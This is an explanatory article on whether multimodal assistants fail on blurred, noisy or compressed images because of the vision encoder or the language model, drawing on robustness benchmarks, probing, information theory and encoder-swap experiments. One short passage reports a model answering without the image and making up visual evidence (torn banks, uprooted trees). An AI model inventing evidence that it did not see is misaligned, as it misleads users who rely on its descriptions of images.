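# Whether multimodal assistants fail on degraded images because of the vision encoder or the language model

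## How a multimodal assistant reads an image and what degradation costs it

A multimodal assistant, also called a vision-language model, is a program that takes an image and a question and writes an answer in ordinary language. ChatGPT and Gemini do this when someone uploads a photo, as do the smaller open models that researchers use for most of their experiments. These programs now process documents, help with medical images and steer robots, and in all of these jobs some of the images are blurry, noisy, dark or heavily compressed. Accuracy falls on such images, often even when a person can still make them out easily. One network in the program turns the image into numbers, and another turns those numbers and the question into words. Researchers disagree about which network causes the drop in accuracy.

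### One photograph, from pixels to answer

Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a woman playing badminton and asks, "What sport is the woman playing?" LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because its design is very simple. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from a vision encoder, a connector and a language model.

The model first resizes the photo to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide. That gives 24 rows of 24 squares, or 576 patches, each showing perhaps a bit of net or part of a sleeve. The vision encoder, a network named CLIP, converts each patch into a feature vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. In each of its 24 layers, CLIP updates each patch's vector using the vectors for the other patches. The final vector for a patch of racket strings can therefore include information about the arm beside it,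 and damage in one patch can also affect the vectors for others.

The language model works on vectors of a different length, so the connector, a small two-layer network, converts the encoder's vectors to that length. *X-LLaVA* (2024), which describes a bilingual descendant of the model, gives the sizes for a larger version, in which the connector takes in 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers and outputs 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. Each output vector, called an image token, represents one piece of the picture, and the language model processes it the same way it processes the vector for a word.

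The 576 image tokens go in front of the question, and the language model processes the whole sequence. In the 7-billion-parameter version, that model is Vicuna, which has 32 layers according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, outputs one, and repeats until the answer is complete.

A language model of this type runs from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the image tokens, which come before the question, therefore cannot draw on it. They are the same whether the user asks about the sport or about the colour of the woman's shoes. The tokens that follow must find the relevant evidence among them.

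Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the same three parts with one extra step. Its encoder also uses 14-pixel patches, so a 448 by 448 pixel photo yields 1,024 of them. The connector then joins the vectors of each group of four neighbouring patches end to end and compresses them into a single vector of 3,584 numbers. This leaves 256 image tokens to enter a 28-layer language model, according to figures in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). Larger pictures produce more tokens because the model does not resize every picture to the same size. *VTCBench* (2025) calculates 1,024 tokens for an image of 896 by 896 pixels.

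The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes much the same design, with a newer encoder, SigLIP-2, and again a two-layer connector that merges every four patches into one. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models that turn a photograph into anywhere from about 70 to 576 image tokens. One of the seven, Gemma 4 12B, has no encoder.

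### Separate training, then a join

CLIP was trained on pairs of images and captions to give each image and its own caption similar vectors. It was never trained to answer questions. Vicuna was trained on text. The tutorial notes *Large Multimodal Models* (2023) describe how the LLaVA recipe joins the two in two stages. The first stage trains the model to write captions and changes only the connector. The second trains it to follow instructions about images and changes both the connector and the language model. The encoder stays frozen throughout, meaning that its internal settings don't change after CLIP's own training. For LLaVA-1.5, the two stages used 558,000 and 665,000 examples respectively, far less data than either network had already been trained on.

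This history is why it makes sense to attribute failures to the vision encoder and the language model separately. If CLIP turns a blurry racket into useless numbers, LLaVA's later training could not have corrected CLIP. The language model receives the picture only as image tokens. A researcher can stop the program once those tokens are produced and examine them, for instance with a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a given fact can still be read from the features.

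The encoder and language model in Qwen2.5-VL are harder to treat as independent components with their own strengths and faults, because they have had a long time to adapt to each other. Alibaba trained the encoder on 1.5 trillion tokens with the language model frozen, then trained the whole model on another 2.6 trillion. It froze the encoder only for the final stages of instruction and preference training. The language model still receives information about the picture only through the image tokens.

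### Fifteen ways to spoil a picture

A degradation here is a change that makes an image worse without changing the correct answer. When researchers create one artificially, at a chosen strength, it is usually called a corruption. Most experiments take their corruptions from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced 15 of them, in four groups, to test programs that name the object in a photo.

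| Group | Corruption | Where it comes from in ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light |
| | Shot noise | Light arriving in discrete particles |
| | Impulse noise | Bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A lens out of focus |
| | Frosted glass blur | A frosted window or panel |
| | Motion blur | A fast-moving camera |
| | Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards the object |
| Weather | Snow | Snowfall in front of the scene |
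| | Frost | Ice crystals on the lens |
| | Fog | Fog around the objects |
| | Brightness | Changes in daylight |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting and the object's own colour |
| | Elastic transformation | Stretching or squeezing of small regions |
| | Pixelation | Enlargement of a low-resolution image |
| | JPEG compression | Saving the file in a smaller form |

Each of the 15 types of damage comes at five severities, with 5 the worst, which makes 75 combinations. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure the average harm from everyday damage. Their test differs from work on adversarial images, in which an attacker calculates a tiny change to fool one particular model.

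Artificial damage helps researchers locate the cause of a failure because they have clean and damaged versions of the same photo and can compare the model's two runs step by step. However, it may not resemble real damage. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, a 2025 benchmark with its own set of 40 corruption types, checked this for motion blur. The researchers added synthetic blur to 4,913 sharp photos and compared the results with really blurry photos, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. The distance from the really blurry photos was 22.9 for the sharp photos and 15.9 for the synthetically blurred ones. The researchers considered this a faithful approximation, but the synthetic blur reduced the distance by only about 30%, and the check covers only one kind of damage.

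### Answers that need no picture

A model can answer some questions correctly without using the image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) reported that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" in a widely used set of questions about photographs. A program that always answered "tennis" would get that share right without seeing any of the photographs. The answer a language model would favour from the question and general knowledge alone is called its language prior.

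Measuring the prior is easy, because the language model inside an assistant is complete in itself. *BTS* (2026) describes the usual method: delete the image tokens and run the same network on the same question. If $f_\theta$ is the network, $x$ the question and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer already written, the probabilities for the next word are

$$p_{\text{blind}} = \text{softmax}\big(f_\theta(\varnothing, x, y_{<t})\big),$$

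where the empty set $\varnothing$ takes the place of the image. (Softmax is the function that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities.) The share of questions a model gets right in this condition is its blind baseline.

If the badminton photo is blurred until the game is unrecognisable, a model that relies on its prior will answer "tennis" and be wrong. With an equally blurred photo of a tennis match, the same answer is correct, and a plain accuracy score counts it as if the model had recognised the game.

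The blind baseline depends heavily on the questions. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% accuracy from text alone on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image but only 5–9% without it. A recent frontier model does no better when the questions depend on the picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra without the images and videos, and it passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts.

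It did pass 67 of them at least once, mostly by luck on two-way questions, but in one case the question's wording gave away the answer. The question asked what recent physical process had created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing", and what visible evidence supported the conclusion. Without any picture, GPT-6 Astra answered that a flash flood or debris flow had scoured the channel, and made up torn banks and uprooted trees as evidence.

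### What the damage costs

Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, measured the loss in accuracy for three small open models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They tested the models on RealWorldQA, which has 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes, and applied all 15 common corruptions at severity 5. The table gives accuracy in per cent before any attempt to restore it.

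| | InternVL3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ovis2-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 62.5 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 54.1 | 50.8 | 58.9 |
| Defocus blur | 55.3 | 53.9 | 59.0 |
| Snow | 53.4 | 51.8 | 56.0 |
| Contrast | 52.3 | 50.1 | 57.0 |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 54.4 | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| Average loss, in points | 8.1 | 12.3 | 10.4 |

At the harshest degradation setting, Qwen2.5-VL-3B loses 12.3 points and gives over a third more wrong answers than on clean images. It beats InternVL3-2B on clean images but falls slightly behind it on degraded ones, so accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to which model will handle degradation better. These results come from one benchmark and from models whose language models all belong to the Qwen2.5 family. The degradation in a typical phone photo would reduce accuracy less.

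Larger commercial models lose accuracy too. On a reduced version of the 40-corruption benchmark, GPT-4o fell from 70.5% to 62.2% and Gemini 2.0 from 79.7% to 73.2%, though both are now old models. On the same questions, LLaVA-1.5 lost only 3.9 points, and MiniGPT-4, which scored 27.7% on clean images, gained 0.6. MiniGPT-4's result is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that extracts little information from clean images has little accuracy to lose when they are degraded.

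Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, correct for this by measuring every loss against the blind baseline. They define a model's visual gain as its accuracy on clean images minus its accuracy with no image, and then divide the loss from a corruption by that gain:

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}} \times 100\%.$$

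If degradation removes 100% of the visual gain, the model scores no better than it would without an image. The study's nine main models had an average visual gain of 46.7 points on MMBench, a broad test of perception, but only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. A ten-point loss would therefore remove about 21% of the average gain on MMBench and 84% on MMMU-Pro. Similarly, how much the degraded images contribute to Qwen2.5-VL-3B's remaining 53.3% on RealWorldQA depends on what the model would score on those questions without images.

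Relative corruption error becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B has a relative corruption error of minus 6.8%, which would mean that degrading the images improved its accuracy. But its visual gain there is only 7.1 points, so the apparent improvement is about half a point, or two or three questions out of 532.

### Looking bad and doing harm

How bad an altered image looks to people is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. Saxena and colleagues tested 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three strengths. On MMBench, a strong reduction in brightness, which visibly darkens a picture, lowered scores by 1.6 points on average. Mild frosted-glass blur, which a person might hardly notice, lowered them by 8.1 points, and did more harm than the strongest setting of the same blur. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from strong versions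 of two operations that disturb the fine layout of the image, resampling to a larger size and elastic distortion. Most mild alterations had almost no effect. The conference version of *VLM-RobustBench* widens the comparison to 15 models, including the commercial GPT-5.4-mini, and reaches the same conclusion.

The comparison depends on what counts as "mild" blur and "strong" darkening, and a different choice would change the numbers. But the brightness results on RealWorldQA agree with it. At severity 5, the brightness change lowered the scores of the three models that Piórczyński and colleagues tested by 0.9 to 4.0 points, far less than noise did. Some of the other alterations in *VLM-RobustBench* aren't relevant to the question. Turning a picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, but a flip can change the correct answer to a question about what is above or below, so part of that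 drop may not be a failure.

Saxena and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the patches. Darkening leaves edges in place, while frosted-glass blur moves pixels around within a small area, so a patch's contents no longer match the patterns the encoder learned. If they are right, the encoder is at fault. But this is a guess based on the pattern of losses, and accuracy scores alone cannot confirm it because they reflect only the final answer.

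Suppose a model is shown the blurry badminton photo and answers "tennis". Veikherman and colleagues, writing about errors in general, distinguish two possible causes. In a representation failure, the blur has left nothing in the image tokens that distinguishes badminton from tennis, so any language model could answer correctly only by luck. In a utilisation failure, the tokens still contain the difference, but the language model did not use it.

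## What it means to say that one part caused the failure

Asking where a failure originates runs several questions together. Suppose LLaVA-1.5 sees the blurry badminton photo and answers "tennis". To find out why, a researcher would have to work through five questions, roughly in the order in which the model processes the picture:

1. Do the blurred pixels still contain enough to tell badminton from tennis?
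2. Do the features that the encoder computes from those pixels contain it in any form?
3. Do they contain it in a form that this language model can read?
4. Does the language model use it when it writes the answer?
5. Does the language prior, which favours "tennis", override it?

The user sees the same wrong word whatever caused the failure, but the remedies differ greatly. If the image no longer contains the answer, only a better photo will help. A better encoder may change nothing if the language model's prior outweighed good visual evidence.

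### Two kinds of error

Veikherman and colleagues sort errors using a single yes-or-no quantity. Let $X$ be an image together with a question, $Y_X$ the correct answer and $f(X)$ the model's answer. Let $\phi_X$ equal 1 if the model's internal representations contain enough signal to support $Y_X$, and 0 if they don't. Then

$$\text{representation failure:}\quad f(X)\neq Y_X \ \text{ and }\ \phi_X=0,$$

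$$\text{utilisation failure:}\quad f(X)\neq Y_X \ \text{ and }\ \phi_X=1.$$

Every error is one of these two types of failure, but correct answers are not classified, even lucky ones. If the model answers "tennis" for a blurred tennis match purely from its prior, the evidence is as absent as in the badminton case, but there is no error to classify. The number of representation failures therefore understates how often degradation destroys the evidence.

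Researchers cannot observe $\phi_X$ directly, so they infer it using a probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers, not on examples of $\phi_X$. The probe can rely on a spurious cue and indicate evidence that isn't there, or it can miss evidence that is. Any published share of utilisation failures is therefore an estimate that depends on the probe.

Some errors fit the scheme badly because the model has the visual evidence and uses it, but gets a fact about the subject wrong. In an example from *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026), a model recognised a pale tussock moth but placed its native range on the East Coast of North America instead of in Europe and Asia. Veikherman and colleagues accept that $\phi_X$ no longer isolates visual information for questions like this. The two definitions work best when the answer is visible in the picture,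 such as a colour, a sport or a digit.

### What the encoder cannot add

Information theory gives an exact meaning to the idea that an image "contains" an answer. The mutual information $I(Y;D)$ between the correct answer $Y$ and the degraded image $D$ is the amount, in bits, by which seeing $D$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The encoder computes its features $F$ from $D$ alone, and the connector computes the image tokens $T$ from $F$ alone. This makes the sequence $Y \to D \to F \to T$ a Markov chain, in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. For any such chain, the data-processing inequality holds:

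$$I(Y;T)\ \le\ I(Y;F)\ \le\ I(Y;D).$$

In words, image tokens computed from a degraded image cannot carry more information about the answer than that image does.

Suppose half the photos in a blurred set show badminton and half show tennis, so there is one bit of uncertainty about each photo, and an ideal viewer would be exactly 80% sure of the sport in every photo. Each blurred photo then carries about 0.28 bits of information about the sport, and the ideal viewer gets 80% of them right. No encoder can turn these photos into tokens that allow a higher score. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the general result that, for any choice between two answers, an ideal classifier makes at least as many errors on processed data as on the original data.

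The limit applies to ideal viewers with unlimited computation. Real language models are nothing like that, so processing can help them a great deal.

### Present is not the same as readable

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with intercepted messages in code. In the sense of the inequality, the messages contain the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To anyone else they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to run:

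$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid T).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for the best predictor in the family without the tokens, and the second is the uncertainty that remains with them. Processing can increase this usable information, as when a message is decrypted or an encoder turns pixels into features from which a simple classifier can name the object. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the features make existing information more usable without creating new information.

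Without this distinction, the definition of a representation failure would apply to almost no cases. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows why for BERT, a network that turns sentences into vectors. If BERT gives every sentence unique vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. The same reasoning applies to pictures. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes in 338,688 colour values (336 by 336 pixels in three colours) and puts out 589,824 numbers, which is enough to give every picture unique features. If it does, the features contain all the information in the pixels, and a representation failure can happen only when the pixels lack the answer.

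Pimentel and colleagues set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic, although rounding could erase the difference between two very similar blurred photos. Even so, "in any form" is too weak a test to be useful. The value of $\phi_X$ therefore has to depend on a reader of limited ability, which in practice is the researcher's probe.

A probe may be able to read "badminton" from the image tokens while the language model can't, because the model never learned to use numbers arranged in that way. The definitions class this as a utilisation failure, but it is hard to attribute to one part, because retraining the encoder or the connector might fix it just as well as retraining the language model.

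### Two ways a later stage can help

A later stage can make information easier to read. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured this by comparing image features from before and after the connector, using photos of 200 bird species. For each photo, they checked whether the five photos with the most similar features included the same species. With Qwen2.5-VL, this search succeeded for 11.7% of photos before the connector and 26.4% after it. The connector cannot have added information about the birds, so it must have rearranged the features in a way that suits this kind of search. With LLaVA, success instead fell from 21.8% to 17.2%.

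Turgeman and Tirer prove that such help is possible even for a very good classifier with clean training data. They study points that belong to two classes, scattered around two opposite centres in a space of $d$ dimensions. The classifier estimates each centre from $N$ examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. Its error rate is approximately

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{N}\left(1+\frac{d}{2S}\right)+\frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right),$$

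where $S$ measures how far apart the classes are relative to their spread, and $Q(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. With $S=4$, $N=100$ and $d=1{,}000$, the error rate is about 9.2%. If a processing step first squeezes the data into 100 dimensions while keeping the centres equally far apart, it falls to about 3.0%. An ideal classifier would make 2.3% errors either way. The step adds no information and only removes dimensions in which the classifier's estimates were mostly noise. The benefit disappears as the number of training examples grows without limit.

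A classifier that can't be retrained may benefit from processing for a simpler reason, which is that processing can make new data look more like its training data. Turgeman and Tirer call this point trivial. Sharpening a blurry photo might likewise help an assistant that learned mostly from clear ones.

The language model can also add knowledge that did not come from the picture. If 90% of the blurred sports photos show tennis, instead of half, a language model that has learned this starts with only 0.47 bits of uncertainty and can get 90% right by always answering "tennis", without using the images. Prior knowledge can also fill a local gap. If blur has wiped out the third letter of a red road sign that reads S, T, smudge, P, the language model can still answer "STOP" without recovering the O from the smudge. How much it should rely on such knowledge depends on how weak the visual evidence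 is.

### Dividing the blame

If later stages can make up for earlier ones, the value of improving one part depends on the other. The following invented numbers are the accuracy, in per cent, of four assistants on the same blurred images.

| | Weak language model | Strong language model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encoder | 50 | 54 |
| Strong encoder | 58 | 72 |

With the weak language model, the better encoder adds 8 points. With the strong one it adds 18. Similarly, the better language model adds 4 points or 14, depending on the encoder. The two upgrades made separately would add 12 points in total, but together they add 22. The extra 10 points are the interaction:

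$$72-58-54+50=10.$$

Those 10 points can't be attributed to either part alone. They might arise if the strong encoder preserves faint details that only the strong language model can use.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, can still divide the 22-point gain between the two parts by averaging each part's contribution over the possible orders of upgrading. The encoder adds 8 points if it is upgraded first and 18 if it is upgraded second, so its share is 13. The language model adds 4 or 14, so its share is 9. The shares add up to the full 22 points because the rule gives each part half of the interaction.

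That convention is reasonable, but it hides how much a developer would gain by replacing only one part. The shares would also be 13 and 9 if the four accuracies were 50, 63, 59 and 72, with no interaction. A developer who replaced only the encoder would gain 13 points in that case and 8 in the original one. The table also covers only blurred images. If the strong encoder added just as much on clear photos, it would be a better encoder in general, and its gain would not be specific to blur.

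*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an attempt to assign blame for failures in a real system that wrote captions for photos. A detector listed the objects, a language model wrote 500 candidate sentences from the list, and a ranker chose one. The researchers paid people to correct each component's output, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. Before any corrections, 57.8% of captions were satisfactory. Correcting only the detector raised this to 68.0%, only the language model to 59.3%, and only the ranker to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The separate gains add up to 27.5 points and the joint gain was 29.1, so on average the interaction between corrections was small.

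Errors on individual pictures were harder to trace to one part. For one photo with no blender, the system wrote "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed a blender with low confidence, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the ranker had picked that sentence. In another case, the system described a teddy bear on top of a computer that wasn't in the photo. When people corrected the detector's list, the new caption was worse and included a person who wasn't there either.

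In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) trace the difficulty to a missing specification. In tax software, an engineer can check the computed income and the computed deductions separately, because the rules fix what each should be. Learned components have no such rules, and a later component may have learned to compensate for an earlier one's usual mistakes. The problem is worse in a multimodal assistant, because nobody can write down the 1,024 numbers that the vision encoder should output for a patch of racket strings, whereas people could correct a list of objects by hand.

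### Hard cases

Suppose motion blur has smeared a number plate so badly that many different plates would have produced the same pixels. If the assistant gives a wrong number, $\phi_X$ is 0 and the error is a representation failure by definition. But no encoder could have recovered the number from those pixels, so neither part is at fault for not reading the plate. The language model is at fault separately if it invents a number instead of answering that the plate is illegible. To blame the encoder, a researcher has to show both that the pixels contained the answer and that the tokens lack it.

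Experiments can accidentally degrade an image so much that it no longer contains the answer. When Veikherman and colleagues added noise to objects at their highest setting, they reduced each pixel to about 32% of its value and added much stronger random variation. They judged that the correct answer was no longer recoverable, and for their main analysis they chose a milder setting at which the objects stayed identifiable. Vo and colleagues instead degraded each image step by step until the model stopped recognising the object. That point depends on the model and may come well before the image loses the information needed to identify the object.

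Suppose an assistant is shown a red traffic light in fog and answers "green", although a probe can read "red" from the image tokens. This is by definition a utilisation failure, the kind to which Veikherman and colleagues attribute most of their two models' errors on ordinary photos. But if the same assistant answers "red" when the fog clears, the fog caused the error by changing the image tokens, since the language model and the question are the same in both runs. The tokens from the foggy photo may be only weak evidence for "red", while those from the clear photo were strong evidence. In that case, the encoder weakened the evidence and the language model failed to use what remained, so improving either one might fix the answer.

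It is also hard to prove that the prior overrode the evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, labels every wrong answer that matches the model's usual bias towards "yes" or "no" as "prior-override", but a model that received no visual information would make the same errors. Zhang also passed the contents of the language model's middle layers through its own output step to see whether the correct answer was present there. On yes-or-no questions about objects, it was present for 95–100% of the wrong "no" answers but for fewer than 5% of the wrong "yes" answers. Middle layers that favoured "yes" regardless of the image would produce the same pattern, so the correct answer can be readable inside a model without having come from the image.

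The connector can also lose the information needed to answer. Suppose a small digit fills one of the four patches that Qwen2.5-VL's connector merges into a single token, and the digit is lost in the merge. The digit is then present in the encoder's output but missing from the image tokens, so the diagnosis depends on which of the two the researcher tests. It makes sense to test the tokens, because they are all the language model receives of the image. The error then counts as a representation failure caused by the connector rather than the encoder.

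Li and colleagues found a possible real case in LLaVA, whose connector does not merge patches. The model answered "18" when asked for the fifth number in a photo, which was 8. They had trained a separate network to reconstruct the encoder's features from the connector's output, and the ten patches it reconstructed worst included patches showing the 8. They concede that the reconstruction network itself may have caused the poor reconstruction. They found no clear relation between reconstruction errors and wrong answers in Qwen2.5-VL.

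The last difficulty is that some parts were trained together. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder spent much of its training alongside the language model, so its features suit that language model and may not suit any other. If the pair handles fog badly, one can say either that the encoder produces poor features for fog or that the language model never learned to use them, and there may be no fact that settles which is right. Gemma 4 12B has no encoder, but Bhutani and colleagues can still compare its internal image states for clean and degraded photos. This shows that a researcher can find where a model loses evidence without attributing the loss to a named part.

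### What each kind of experiment can establish

Swapping in a different encoder or language model can show that the new part raises accuracy on degraded images with the particular model it is paired with, but it cannot explain any single error. If the connector needs retraining, the swap changes more than one part.

A successful probe shows that the probe can extract the correct answer from the features, but not that the language model can extract it or uses it. A failed probe does not show that the answer is absent, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available.

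Copying internal values from a clean run into a degraded run can show that those values are enough to restore the answer, but not that the damage began there, because later layers inherit damage from earlier ones. The values that most influence an answer are also not always the ones that restore it. Juanico (2026), in *Readout ≠ Recovery*, hid objects from Qwen3-VL-4B and found that repairing the 250 internal values most responsible for its written coordinates did not by itself restore its ability to locate the objects.

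## Exchanging encoders, connectors and language models

An exchange experiment replaces one part of an assistant, keeps the rest unchanged, and measures again how much accuracy the assistant loses on blurry photos. If the vision encoder is responsible for the loss, a different encoder should change it, and the same applies to the language model. The main difficulty is keeping the rest of the assistant unchanged.

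### What else changes

LLaVA-1.5's connector learned to convert CLIP's vectors, and it doesn't work with vectors from an unrelated encoder. A researcher who installs a new encoder therefore has to retrain the connector, and usually also fine-tunes the language model, which adapts it to the new features. If the new assistant performs better on foggy images, some of the improvement may come from this retraining rather than the new encoder.

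Changing the encoder often changes the input resolution too. CLIP at 336 by 336 pixels gives LLaVA 576 image tokens, while an encoder with the same patch size at 224 by 224 pixels gives it 256. Small print may be legible at one resolution but not the other, whether or not the image is blurred.

Comparing finished assistants avoids the retraining but varies even more factors at once. The three small models that Piórczyński and colleagues tested all have Qwen2.5 language models, yet they lost quite different amounts of accuracy, so the language model's family doesn't determine the loss. But the three also differ in size, encoder, connector and training data, any of which could explain the difference.

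Researchers often report relative losses or ratios of errors, which can mislead badly when the models differ on clean images. *Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?*, a 2026 CVPR workshop paper by Mireku, Attah-Anyen and colleagues, compared Qwen2-VL-2B before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. On GQA, a set of questions about objects and their positions, the tuned model's error on degraded images was 0.54 times that of the untuned one. In a second analysis of the same pair, with more corruptions, the ratio was 6.96. Mireku and colleagues warn against concluding from this that tuning made the model far more fragile. The untuned model answered only 30% of the questions about clean images correctly, against 80% for the tuned one, and they attribute the high ratio to the untuned model's near-zero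 performance under some corruptions.

### LLaVA in fog, with four encoders

The most useful comparison of encoders on ordinary degradations is a by-product of research on adversarial images, which are altered to fool a model. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) kept the design of LLaVA-1.5, with its 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model, and compared CLIP with encoders trained on such images (adversarial training).

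Two of these encoders, FARE and Sim-CLIP, are versions of CLIP briefly fine-tuned with adversarial training. Their developers kept the encoders' features close to CLIP's so that they would work in a finished LLaVA without retraining the connector or the language model. ViT-G is a different, larger network, with about 1 billion parameters compared with CLIP's 304 million, and its adversarial training used web-scale data. The researchers trained a new connector for ViT-G and fine-tuned the language model with the usual LLaVA recipe.

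Each assistant wrote short captions for everyday photos from a collection called COCO. The score, CIDEr, measures how well a caption agrees with captions that people wrote for the same photo, and it can exceed 100. If $S_1$ is the score at the mildest severity of a corruption and $S_5$ the score at the harshest, the reported loss is

$$\text{relative fall}=\frac{S_1-S_5}{S_1}\times 100\%.$$

The table gives this fall for some of the 15 common corruptions, with the mean of all 15 in the last row.

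| | CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model retrained for this encoder | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 56.7 |
| Contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Motion blur | 21.6 | 61.4 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 58.9 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 48.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 27.9 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Mean of all 15 | 24.3 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 34.2 |

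The encoders' ranking depends on the corruption. CLIP is far ahead in fog, but ViT-G is ahead in Gaussian noise, and CLIP comes last under JPEG compression. A researcher who tested only noise and compression would therefore choose ViT-G and miss CLIP's advantage in bad weather. This may be because noise and compression alter fine pixel detail, somewhat like the changes used in adversarial training, while fog and low contrast weaken the broad differences between light and dark areas.

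The comparison between CLIP and FARE is the most informative about the encoder, because FARE uses the connector and language model that LLaVA had learned with CLIP. Changing the encoder's weights alone raised the loss in fog from 14.5% to 84.3%. The foggy features may still have contained the content of the photo. Vicuna, the language model, never trained on FARE's features, and foggy ones may have been especially unfamiliar, so retraining might remove some of the loss. The language model used with ViT-G was retrained and the loss was still 56.7%, but ViT-G differs from FARE in so many other ways that the gap between them can't be attributed to retraining.

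The relative fall also does not show which assistant writes better captions. On clean photos, CLIP's assistant scored 126.5 and ViT-G's scored 110.4. The falls are measured from severity 1, but the tables do not give the scores at that severity. If those scores were close to the clean ones, CLIP's assistant would score about 84 in the heaviest Gaussian noise and ViT-G's about 80, despite ViT-G's smaller relative fall. On the same assumption, ViT-G would beat CLIP at severity 5 on only one of the 15 corruptions, frosted-glass blur. CLIP may well remain the better choice for captioning noisy photos.

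Malik and colleagues repeated the test with questions instead of captions, and the losses were much smaller. In fog, FARE's assistant lost 84.3% of its caption score but only 21.0% of its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photos. A caption that describes the wrong scene scores almost nothing, but a model that gets little information from the photo can still answer many yes-or-no questions correctly. The ranking also changed. In Gaussian noise, ViT-G lost less than CLIP on VQAv2 (12.8% against 19.2%) but slightly more on OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge (18.2% against 16.5%). The paper's other tests used 500 images per dataset, and at that size a gap of under two points means little.

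*BRAVE* (2024) had already compared eight encoders on ordinary photos under one training recipe and found none that was consistently best across captioning and question answering. It therefore combined several encoders in one assistant. Malik and colleagues also combined encoders, pairing ViT-G with CLIP. The pair scored 125.9 on clean photos, almost as much as CLIP alone, but only 18.1 under an adversarial attack, compared with 93.2 for ViT-G alone. A combination might do much better on ordinary degradations such as fog, because these don't target the weaker encoder as an attacker can.

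### Controlling for size and resolution

In the 2025 comparison, ViT-G was larger than the other encoders, and FARE and Sim-CLIP had been fine-tuned at 224 by 224 pixels. Malik, Naseer and Khan tried to remove both differences in a 2026 follow-up, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP at 336 by 336 pixels and added AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder the same size as CLIP that was adversarially trained on a web-scale set of image-text pairs.

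On clean COCO photos, the assistant with AdvXLCLIP-L scored 120.3 and the one with CLIP scored 121.3. Under the strongest attack, the scores were 53.1 with AdvXLCLIP-L, 17.9 with FARE and 1.6 with CLIP. An encoder can therefore make an assistant more robust to attack without being larger, and with little loss on clean images. The Sim-CLIP scores match the 2025 scores to the second decimal place, so it is unclear whether they come from a retrained encoder.

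The 2025 paper also reports a very direct exchange of encoders, using attacked images. Malik and colleagues calculated tiny changes to COCO photos that cut the caption score of LLaVA with CLIP from 126.5 to 3.0. They then gave the same altered photos to LLaVA with FARE, which scored 117.4, about the same as on clean photos. The connector and language model were the same in both tests, so the failure depended almost entirely on using CLIP as the encoder.

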